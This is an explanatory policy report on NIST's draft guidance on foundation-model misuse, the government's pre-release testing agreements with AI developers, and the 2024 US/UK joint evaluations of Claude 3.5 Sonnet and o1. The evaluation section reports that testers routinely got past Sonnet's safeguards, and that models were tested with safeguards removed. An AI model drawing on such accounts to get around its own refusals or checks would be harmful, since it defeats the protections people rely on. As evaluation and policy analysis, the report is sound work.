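Schuett and colleagues list several benefits of publishing a model's weights. Researchers can study the model, outsiders can check the developer's claims, and control over the technology is less concentrated in a few companies. They weigh these benefits against the developer's loss of control over safeguards and users.

SIIA objected most strongly to Objective 5, on deciding whether to release a model. It expected readers to interpret managing the risk as reducing possible harm to zero, which would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for one that publishes its weights. The Center for Data Innovation also requested guidance tailored to open and closed models in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

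Schuett and colleagues agreed that developers of open models needed different treatment, but they wanted these developers to be more cautious, by considering alternatives to open release and assessing highly capable models more thoroughly. They also thought nobody should openly release a model more capable than all existing ones. MIRI preferred that developers offer powerful models through an API, so that they could withdraw one that turned out to be more capable than expected.

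NIST describes the second draft as more useful to developers of open models and easier for them to apply proportionately. The institute added "if necessary" to the title of the objective on protecting a model from theft. Such protection makes little sense for a model that anyone may download. The institute also deleted a warning from Objective 5 that sharing the weights can severely limit a developer's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. Titus and Langevin had specifically praised that warning as a candid account of what safeguards can do for open models. The second draft also dropped a recommendation to look for other ways of spotting misuse when people run a model independently.

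The second draft also addressed some concerns of commenters who favored caution. In Appendix B, the institute suggests offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights, and it kept a warning that publication is very hard to reverse. It also advises developers of open models to collect reports of misuse and to work with the websites that host models against versions altered to make misuse easier. However, the institute did not adopt the proposal to hold back the weights of a model more capable than all others.

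These changes make the guidance easier to follow for a company that publishes its model's weights, but partly because they leave out the problem of monitoring how people use the model, which the company can't solve.

### Absolute or marginal risk

A model's *absolute* risk is all the misuse risk it poses in a given setting, including harm that people could have done without it. SIIA wanted the institute to look at marginal risk. It cited a report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. That agency's staff had used marginal risk to avoid stricter limits on open models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Titus and Langevin complained that the first draft did not mention the distinction between absolute and marginal risk, and suggested that developers also assess a model's absolute capabilities.

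The institute had already asked developers to compare a model with the other resources available to an attacker, but had not used the term "marginal risk". The second draft covers only marginal risk, and the baseline includes existing AI models.

Measuring a model's added risk against models already released is reasonable for a single release, but it may work less well over many, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rival had already released a model with which 20% of novices could break into Larkfield's practice network. With the first version of Larkfield's safeguards, 22% could still break in, so its model would add only two percentage points. Compared with the 5% who succeeded without AI, it would add 17. A fixed baseline would prevent this drift, but the institute did not recommend one. The drift is harder to reverse when a model's weights are open, because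 nobody can withdraw them.

### Accidents, misalignment and agents

The Center for AI Policy considered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as important a concern as misuse. It accepted the draft's narrower scope but asked NIST either to expand the guidance later or to write a counterpart on misalignment. MIRI also hoped for later guidance and added that the two dangers overlap, because a malicious user who runs a powerful model without proper security might cause an accident as well as the harm they intended.

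The institute left accidental harm out of the second draft as well, with a small exception. In the appendix on chemical and biological risks, it suggests that developers might also consider unintentional harm by researchers with too little safety expertise. The government addressed unintended actions by AI agents in a separate document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

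People can also misuse agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. Schuett and colleagues warned that a developer who reads only an agent's written output might miss what it is doing. They recommended monitoring agents' effects on their surroundings and finding ways for agents to identify themselves to the people and software they deal with. The Center for Data Innovation worried that misuse could spread through networks of AI systems. The second draft's objective on monitoring makes no specific recommendation on either point, which matters more now that models routinely work as agents.

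### Who should follow the guidance

SIIA argued that the institute expected too much of the companies that train models, because misuse also depends on who adapts, distributes and uses a model. Schuett and colleagues wanted more detail about the businesses that build products on a model and the companies that supply its computing power.

The institute responded with a new section on eight groups, from cloud companies to the general public. For instance, websites that host models can prohibit dangerous uses in their terms of service, and government agencies can enforce the law against people who misuse AI. In the biology appendix, the institute also suggests that AI developers work with companies that make DNA to order, which can screen customers and refuse suspicious requests. This is probably the fullest answer to any of the main criticisms, although the practices are still mainly for the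 initial developer.

Schuett and colleagues also thought the draft covered too many models. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, few if any of which posed a serious risk. They proposed that the institute name models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as likely to be covered, and ask more of their developers than of others. The institute kept its definition of covered models and added only that a developer's size and resources may affect how it applies the practices.

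The second draft is weaker on outside scrutiny. The institute dropped its advice that the people who receive a developer's information should be independent and able to hold the developer to account. It now advises sharing the information with other developers and companies in the supply chain, "as appropriate", to advance the science of AI safety. MIRI had wanted all documentation made public unless publication would be dangerous, and Schuett and colleagues had wanted developers to report some information directly to the government. The institute does suggest that companies consult the government about sensitive findings on chemical and biological risks.

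SIIA, however, feared that detailed public reports could guide attackers and expose companies to lawsuits. The institute partly addressed the first concern in the biology appendix, which lists details that may be better shared only with a limited group, such as newly discovered routes to a weapon.

### The order of the work

In its *Response to the RFC* (request for comments) on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. It also wanted to split Objective 6 in two, because collecting information about misuse and responding to it are different jobs. The Center for AI Policy asked for a roadmap showing when to carry out each practice. Titus and Langevin, however, counted the draft's logical progression among its strengths.

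The institute kept the seven objectives in the same order and did not split Objective 6. It added a circular diagram that matches the objectives to stages of development and shows that planning, protection and disclosure may be relevant throughout. It also put the forecast of a model's capabilities before the threat profiles, which makes sense because a developer needs some idea of what a model will do before working out who might misuse it. In its second comment, the Center for AI Policy welcomed the extra detail on timing.

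IAPS had also asked developers to consider how access to other software affects what a model can do. The institute now recommends testing a model during training, after training and once it is part of a product, and adjusting its instructions and software tools to get the best performance from it.

### Still a draft

NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. Commenters included the Center for AI Policy and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. NIST does not appear to have published a final version or withdrawn the draft. In December 2025, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft as "processing consultation" in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. In March 2026, NIST's notice still presented the January 2025 version as the latest.

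NIST has since covered parts of the subject in narrower documents. It announced one in *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a bulletin of 2 November 2026 ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for "super intelligence"). The document reports on a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed incidents that included misuse and unintended actions by AI systems. Future work may include new resources to help developers prepare for incidents, which would overlap with the draft's advice on monitoring and reporting.

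On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on another draft, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Measuring uplift was a main subject of the appendices added in January 2025, so developers may eventually get finished guidance on it even if NIST never completes the original document.

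## What did OpenAI and Anthropic agree to?

OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test their major new models before and after release. The institute announced both agreements on 29 August 2024, while it was taking comments on the first draft of its misuse guidance. The guidance advised developers on how to test their own models, while the agreements allowed government staff to test them as well. The agreements do not seem to be public, so most of what outsiders know comes from a short NIST announcement and a few statements by the companies.

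### The announced terms

NIST described each agreement as a framework for receiving models, which suggests that the institute and the company would still work out the details for each model. They would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

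NIST expected the work to cover "a range of risk areas" but did not name them, so the agreements may have extended beyond deliberate misuse. NIST did not say that models would need approval before release, or that the companies had promised to wait for the institute's results.

### What a memorandum of understanding is in law

Each agreement is a *memorandum of understanding*, a written record of how two parties intend to work together. To decide whether to enforce one, an American court would look beyond its name and ask whether the parties meant to bind themselves, whether their promises were definite enough to enforce, and whether each gave something in return. Government agencies often choose a memorandum to cooperate without creating a contract.

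Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, says that neither memorandum is legally binding. If that is right, and Anthropic had launched a model without showing it to the institute, the institute could have complained or ended the collaboration, but it could not have asked a court to stop the launch or award damages.

The government's staff are probably under stricter obligations than the companies, which could refuse to hand over a model without breaking the law. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, whatever the memorandum contains, so a tester who leaked a model's details could face prosecution. The companies may also have asked testers to sign binding non-disclosure agreements, which are common for unreleased products.

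### What remains unknown

Neither NIST nor the two companies seem to have released the memoranda, and no copy seems to have become public through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies.

People have used FOIA to ask about related subjects. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between the institute's staff and members of its industry consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought a framework for reviewing models before release, which the White House had completed by 1 August 2026. The nonprofit sued four federal offices in September because, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), they had not produced any documents.

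A request for the 2024 memoranda might produce only part of the text, because agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They must still release whatever they can reasonably separate from that information.

In its announcement, NIST left out most of what an outsider would need to judge how thorough the tests could be:

- which models count as "major", and whether an update to an existing model does;
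- how long before a release the institute would receive a model, and how long it could keep testing;
- whether testers would get the model's weights, a version without safeguards, or only what customers would see;
- whether anyone had to publish the results, and whether the company could edit or block a report;
- what would happen if a test revealed a serious danger;
- when the agreements would expire, and whether either side could leave early.

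Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, gave the institute its model three days before launch. The testers could run automated exercises but would not have time to repeat Larkfield's week-long trial with novices. If they received only the version meant for customers, the model might refuse their requests, and they would learn little about what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. Even if they found a serious danger, Larkfield could still launch on schedule.

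In its draft guidance, the institute advised developers to give red teams at least as much knowledge of a system as an attacker would have. NIST did not say whether the institute had secured that level of knowledge for its own testers.

The government has stronger powers over models outside these agreements. In June 2026, according to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

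### What the companies said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models", SC Media reported. He added that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". Jackson took the remark as a dig at SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The state Assembly had passed the bill the day before, and unlike the memoranda, it carried penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

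Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the collaboration would offer a framework for the rest of the world. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, expected it to help the company find and reduce risks before a model was widely used. None of the three promised in these statements to publish the test results or to delay a release because of them.

### The access Britain already had

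Clark also pointed out that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. UK AISI then shared its results with the American institute under a partnership the two had signed in April, according to MeriTalk. The US institute had therefore seen test results for an Anthropic model before August, but the new agreements let it run its own tests and choose its own questions.

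NIST called the agreements "first-of-their-kind". They were the first between the US government and AI companies, but Britain had already obtained pre-release access in at least one case. Too little is public to tell which country had the better terms.

The agreements went further than the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that 16 companies had made those commitments by August 2024, and that the new agreements also provided for the government to review models.

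Access is useful only if there are enough people to do the testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) put the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even with identical access, the British institute could probably test more models or test each one for longer.

### Renegotiation under Trump

The collaboration continued after the change of president. NIST (2025) reported in September that the institute, by then renamed CAISI, had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute to find security problems in the two companies' systems.

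The parties later rewrote the memoranda. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, attributes the renegotiation to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and to the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither NIST nor the spokesperson gave the date of the new versions or listed the changes.

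The stated purpose is somewhat different, though. In 2024 NIST presented the agreements as a way to advance AI safety. In 2026 it still hoped they would lead to voluntary product improvements, but it also wanted the government to understand what AI could do and how American developers compared with foreign ones. The 2026 announcement did not contain the word "safety". A single test can serve both purposes, but informing the government gives CAISI a reason to test models even if the companies never change anything as a result.

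### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

On the same day, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before release, assessment afterwards, and research. Elon Musk's xAI had stayed out of the institute's early work with industry in 2024.

Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) links the timing of the companies' agreements to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Google declined to comment on its agreement, and xAI did not immediately respond.

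Microsoft disclosed more in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, explaining that it would develop shared datasets and testing procedures with NIST. The tests would look for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse a model and ways it might fail. At the same time, Microsoft announced an agreement with the British institute that also covers how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft promised to share what it learned from the partnerships, but did not say when or in how much detail.

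Six days later, Rozen of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the three agreements from its website. The old link produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The removal does not show that the agreements were cancelled. The announcement also went out in NIST's email bulletin.

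### Testing without safeguards and in secret

In the May 2026 announcement, NIST said developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. This partly answered a question NIST had left open in 2024. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester cannot tell whether it could do so without its safeguards. Testing it without refusals helps show what an attacker might get by stealing the model's weights or bypassing its safeguards.

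Testing a model without its safeguards doesn't show how dangerous the finished product is. In Larkfield's trials, 25% of novices broke into the practice network with the safeguards off, but only 8% did once the company had added its misuse detector. Evaluators need both versions to judge a release, and NIST did not say how often they get both.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, meaning premises and computer systems where staff are allowed to handle secret information. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator may have to compare it with secret knowledge about weapons, and even the question may reveal some of that knowledge. Microsoft similarly argued for working with governments because they have national security expertise that it could not supply itself.

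The drawback is that a company's engineers may not have clearance to see exactly what their model got right, so they might find out that it is dangerous but not learn enough to fix it.

NIST added that the parties had drafted the agreements to be flexible so that they could respond quickly to advances in AI. This makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but vague terms make it harder to tell whether a company is complying.

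### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI relies on other agencies for much of this expertise and works with them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

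By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. They develop new tests together, assess national security risks and carry out joint red-team exercises. The areas they cover include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

Evaluators from these agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. They bring expertise that NIST's own staff lack. For example, the Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and scientists there can recognise a dangerous answer about them better than almost anyone else.

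It also means the military can learn about a company's unreleased model through an agreement with a standards agency. This could be awkward for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon in spring 2026 over limits on military use of its models, as Insurance Journal noted. NIST did not explain in either announcement what the other agencies may do with what they learn.

### Developers outside the agreements

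Meta was the most prominent American developer without an agreement after May 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. There seems to have been no announcement since then that Meta had signed. The lack of an agreement matters because Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and testing such a model after release may be too late.

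Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary safety commitments that Trump published on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the other signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft does have a testing agreement, but Meta seems not to. Amazon may not have one either, since NIST did not name it in its 2024 or 2026 announcements.

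Chinese developers are outside the agreements too. CAISI has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, one of the best known. CAISI can test a foreign model without the developer's help once the model is public, but that is too late to influence the release.

### The case for and against confidentiality

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service criticised the original agreements for not providing for public transparency about the tests and for leaving out some of the leading AI companies. The May 2026 agreements partly address the second criticism, since five developers now take part, but they do little to improve transparency. NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but did not say how many were pre-release tests.

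There are good reasons to keep some of this work confidential. An unreleased model is commercially valuable, and a detailed report on its weaknesses could help competitors or attackers. If CAISI published its test questions, they could end up in the training data of later models. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attack. CAISI may also fear losing its access if it publishes too much, since the companies can probably leave the agreements whenever they like.

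These reasons justify protecting the models and some of the results, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the terms of the agreements secret. Nobody could copy a model or build a weapon by learning how many days CAISI gets to test it, or whether the company can block a report.

Trump made one such term public in his June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, which asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before sharing them with other trusted partners. But when his administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities that August, a White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News reported that the White House had still not released its testing framework in September (*White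 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

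## What did the first joint tests measure and find?

In late 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release on 22 October and 5 December, respectively. The institutes summarised the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and published a longer technical report on each model. For the most part, neither model was clearly ahead of the best models already available, although o1 solved three cryptography puzzles that no other model could.

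Each institute ran its own tests, and the two helped each other interpret the findings. They tested both models on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They included AI development because a model that can't carry out an attack might still help someone build a model that can. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards. Both models are far weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly useful as a record of how the government began testing unreleased models and how much it could learn in a short time.

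### How the institutes ran the tests

Staff began with a *development set*, practice tasks that would not count towards the results. They read the model's attempts to find failures that had little to do with its ability, such as those caused by a confusing instruction or a broken tool. They fixed the prompts and tools before running the full set of tests. UK AISI warned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that testers can overestimate a model's ability if they tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score.

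The institutes did not keep the two sets of tasks completely separate. In the Sonnet test, staff found a few bugs in the scored tasks after the full run and fixed them. UK AISI also manually gave Sonnet credit for correct answers that it had submitted in the wrong format because of an ambiguous prompt. In the o1 test, problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the development set, made more repairs and ran everything again.

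Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. A language model only produces text, so the testers connected it to a program that turned the text into actions, in a repeating loop:

1. The program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to list the files on a computer. Most models first write out some reasoning.
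3. The program runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the output to the record and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model completes the task or reaches a limit on messages or time. The tools included a command line, Python and, for the cyber tasks, software for reverse-engineering programs. US AISI ran its agents on Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since moved its tests to Inspect.

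For tasks where a user can easily tell whether the model has succeeded, the institutes report *Pass@N*, the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of N attempts. For example, Sonnet solved a challenge called "skilift" in four of its ten attempts, which counts as 1 under Pass@10 but 0.4 under Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@10 is often the better guide to misuse, because an attacker can see whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked and try again if it hasn't.

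The institutes also ran the same tests on *reference models* that were already public. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were the June 2024 version of Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. A score of 35% on hacking puzzles means little by itself, but comparing it with the scores of models already on the market gives some idea of the marginal risk. GPT-4o and the June Sonnet had been in public use for months, so the testers had some idea of what models at that level did in the real world.

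In the full report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI warn that they designed their agents to work especially well with the two Sonnet models, to avoid missing a dangerous improvement in the new version. This may have made Sonnet look better than the OpenAI models, and it makes the results in which Sonnet did no better more convincing.

### The main results

| Test | Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
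|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: cyber challenges for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: cyber challenges for an apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

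The cyber scores are Pass@10, and the others are averages over single attempts.

US AISI took its 40 cyber challenges from Cybench, a public collection that researchers at Stanford University assembled from four hacking competitions. They are *capture the flag* exercises, in which a competitor tries to find a hidden string of text, the flag, by breaking into a system or cracking a code. A computer can score them by checking whether the model submitted the right string. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt.

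Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and o1 solved 18. Neither they nor any reference model solved any of the 16 challenges that, by Cybench's records, took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. According to the full report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one.

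The limit of 100 messages probably made little difference to Sonnet, whose success rate fell by less than 1% when US AISI counted only the first 50 messages. But o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had mostly levelled off, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

UK AISI set 47 challenges. Fifteen came from a public competition, and the other 32 were private, so they were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. Few of the challenges required more skill than an apprentice has. UK AISI also did not test *social engineering*, or tricking people into giving an attacker access, although many real attacks begin that way.

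UK AISI also had a person help Sonnet on three challenges, to see how much assistance it needed. In one, the tester gave the model the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack. In another, the model made a correct plan but could not carry it out. Such tests are more informative than a score for judging whether the model would help a beginner, who would probably get stuck in the same places.

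### A difference of one challenge

On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet scored 32.5% and the best reference models 35%. To judge this difference, it helps to know the *standard error* of Sonnet's score, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if US AISI had picked a different 40 challenges of the same kind. If each challenge counts as 1 when the model solved it at least once and 0 when it never did, Sonnet's average is 13/40, or 0.325. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores vary around that average, is √(0.325 × 0.675), or about 0.47. Dividing this by √40 gives a standard error of about 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points.

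The gap between the models is 2.5 points, which is one challenge and a third of one standard error. The June Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 challenges, one more than the upgraded Sonnet, and each solved the extra one in only one of ten attempts. On single attempts, the upgraded Sonnet was very slightly ahead, with an average success rate of 26.5%, against 25.8% for o1-preview and 25.3% for the June version.

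When US AISI ran the reference models again for the o1 report, the upgraded Sonnet solved 14 challenges and the June version solved 13. The June version had scored higher in the first test, so that test gives no reason to think the upgrade made Sonnet better or worse at these challenges.

The evidence that o1 outperformed the reference models is stronger. Its standard error was 8 points, so the error bars around its 45% and the best reference models' 35% still overlap. However, every model faced the same challenges, and o1 solved all those that the best reference models solved, plus four more. If two models were equally good, and each challenge that only one of them solved was equally likely to be solved by either, one model would solve all four about one time in eight. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, and it concerns a narrow skill.

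UK AISI's results have the same problem with small numbers. The Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level challenges, so Sonnet's 36% against the June version's 29% means it solved five instead of four.

The equivalent result for o1 is also inconsistent. It is 46% in the technical report's opening summary, which would put o1 level with the upgraded Sonnet, but 36% in the results section and in the shorter summary the institutes published alongside the report. UK AISI counted 13 challenges at this level. Six out of 13 is 46%, but no whole number out of 13 comes to 36%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

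### Software and AI development

US AISI tested AI development with MLAgentBench, a public set of exercises in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning program. In one exercise, the agent trains a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% means the agent made no improvement to the program it started with, and 100% means it matched the best human result.

Sonnet averaged 57%. The best reference model, the June Sonnet, scored 48% in the institutes' summary but 46% in the detailed results. US AISI did not consider Sonnet's lead statistically significant because there were so few exercises.

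When US AISI repeated the exercises on the same models for the o1 report, the upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 57% to 49% and the June version's from 46% to 30%. This time US AISI allowed ten attempts instead of five, changed the limits on messages and running time, and reported results for eight exercises instead of nine. These changes, together with chance, moved the June Sonnet's score by 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the two Sonnet versions in the first test. Readers therefore can't safely compare scores across the two reports, even for the same model on a test with the same name.

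On these exercises, o1 averaged 48%, almost the same as o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet. When only the best of ten attempts counted, o1 reached 81% and o1-preview 78%, a difference that is also too small to show which model was better.

UK AISI gave the models software engineering tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, and general reasoning tasks, such as interpreting data or finding information online. Sonnet did better than GPT-4o at general reasoning, 47% against 35%, but did only about as well as its own June version at software engineering. On a few machine-learning tasks that take an expert one to six hours, Sonnet succeeded in 5% of its attempts and o1 in 2%.

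One of these tasks was to write an efficient program that removes duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. UK AISI staff who read Sonnet's attempts saw that it tried more approaches than the other models, but it did not test its programs on a small sample first. It usually went straight to a possible solution without experimenting.

UK AISI reported problems with its data from the Sonnet test. It ran some tasks fewer times than it had intended, and it may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. It also did not check every attempt by hand, so it could have failed an agent that did the work properly but made a small formatting error.

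### Biology with and without tools

US AISI tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. It used five of the eight categories. Those five cover DNA and protein sequences, how to plan gene cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. Biologists with PhD-level expertise had already answered the questions for LAB-Bench's creators, so US AISI could compare the models with people. UK AISI ran biology tests too but did not publish its findings.

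Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts in every category except tables, where it was about as good. The experts had been allowed to use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI then gave the models Python with packages for handling DNA. With these tools, Sonnet's sequence score rose to slightly above the experts' level, but its cloning score showed no clear change.

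Tools also helped o1 with sequences, though it remained a little below the experts. On the cloning questions, o1 matched the experts only when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. US AISI could afford to do this for the 33 cloning questions, but did not try it on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

A model can sometimes do well on a multiple-choice test by ruling out the wrong answers. For the o1 report, US AISI rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. Scores generally fell, but many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA. An automatic grader marks these answers wrong, though a biologist might find them close enough to be useful.

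US AISI used these questions to test general laboratory skills that someone making a dangerous pathogen would also need, but none of the questions concerned weapons. It wrote that it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risks.

### Safeguards, and o1's trouble with tools

Both institutes found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards in the version of Sonnet they received, as earlier research had found with other AI systems. The published report on o1 has no safeguards section. OpenAI had not yet given the tested version all the protections it planned for the public one.

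That version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and all the published scores for o1 reflect these changes. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

One group of UK AISI's tasks suggests how large the effect could be. The agent had to complete simple jobs with tools that might be faulty, and recognise when they were. The older o1-preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts and o1 in 24%. o1 is unlikely to have become that much worse at reasoning, so the problem was probably at least partly in how it used tools. UK AISI counted this group towards software engineering, where o1 scored 50% and the upgraded Sonnet 67%. Across all the tasks that take an expert less than an hour, o1 trailed Sonnet 55% to 58%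 on single attempts but led 84% to 81% when each model had several attempts.

METR had similar difficulties when it separately tested an early version of o1. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, quotes METR's estimate that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR also did not know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. Thezvi worried that such faults would lead evaluators to systematically underestimate new models, and that a company could release a dangerous model after tests made it look harmless.

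Testing before release has a serious weakness: it can underestimate what a model can do. Testers may get a model while its developer is still working on it, whereas the public gets a later version and has months to learn how best to use it. o1's low scores are therefore much weaker evidence of its abilities than its high ones, since a model may fail a software task only because it typed a command in the wrong format.

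### How the tests compare with the institute's own guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote its July 2024 draft guidance for developers, but Practices 4.1 and 4.2, on measuring capabilities and testing safeguards, are a reasonable standard for the institute's own work. The joint tests met some parts of that standard better than others.

The joint tests did best on independence. Government staff chose the questions, did the scoring and had no commercial interest in the launch. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the model's attempts at the hacking challenges, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institutes still depended on the companies for access. UK AISI wrote that good testing required a version of the model without trained refusals,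 the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and technical discussions with the company's own evaluators. The institutes do not appear to say in either report how much of this they received.

The *proxy tasks* that US AISI and UK AISI used, which are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, were a reasonable first step. Neither model could solve the harder hacking challenges, which is somewhat reassuring. But Sonnet with tools did better than human experts on the sequence questions, and by the draft guidance's reasoning, that meant a more realistic test was needed. The institutes agreed and suggested studying whether a model helps people carry out real laboratory work, but they did not publish such a study for either model.

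The draft also asks testers to keep their questions out of the model's training data and to measure any overlap. US AISI took all its capability tests from public collections, which a developer could easily have trained on by accident. UK AISI had less of this problem because some of its cyber challenges were private. Sonnet did slightly worse on those than on the public ones, possibly because it had seen some of the public ones before. The difference was too small and uncertain to change UK AISI's overall conclusions.

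The tests involved much less effort than a determined attacker would make. UK AISI tried only one agent design on the cyber challenges and did not adapt it to particular tasks. Both institutes spent much less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same work, and noted that a user who spent more might get better results. The draft recommends roughly this kind of disclosure, but the institutes did not estimate how large the effect might be. They also note that their error bars do not account for it, so the true uncertainty is larger than the charts show.

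The testers' limited time matters less for the safeguard results, because they got past the safeguards anyway. Under Practice 4.2, Anthropic could not have used this test to argue that Sonnet's built-in refusals made the model safe. It would have had to rely on its other protections or on Sonnet's limited capabilities.

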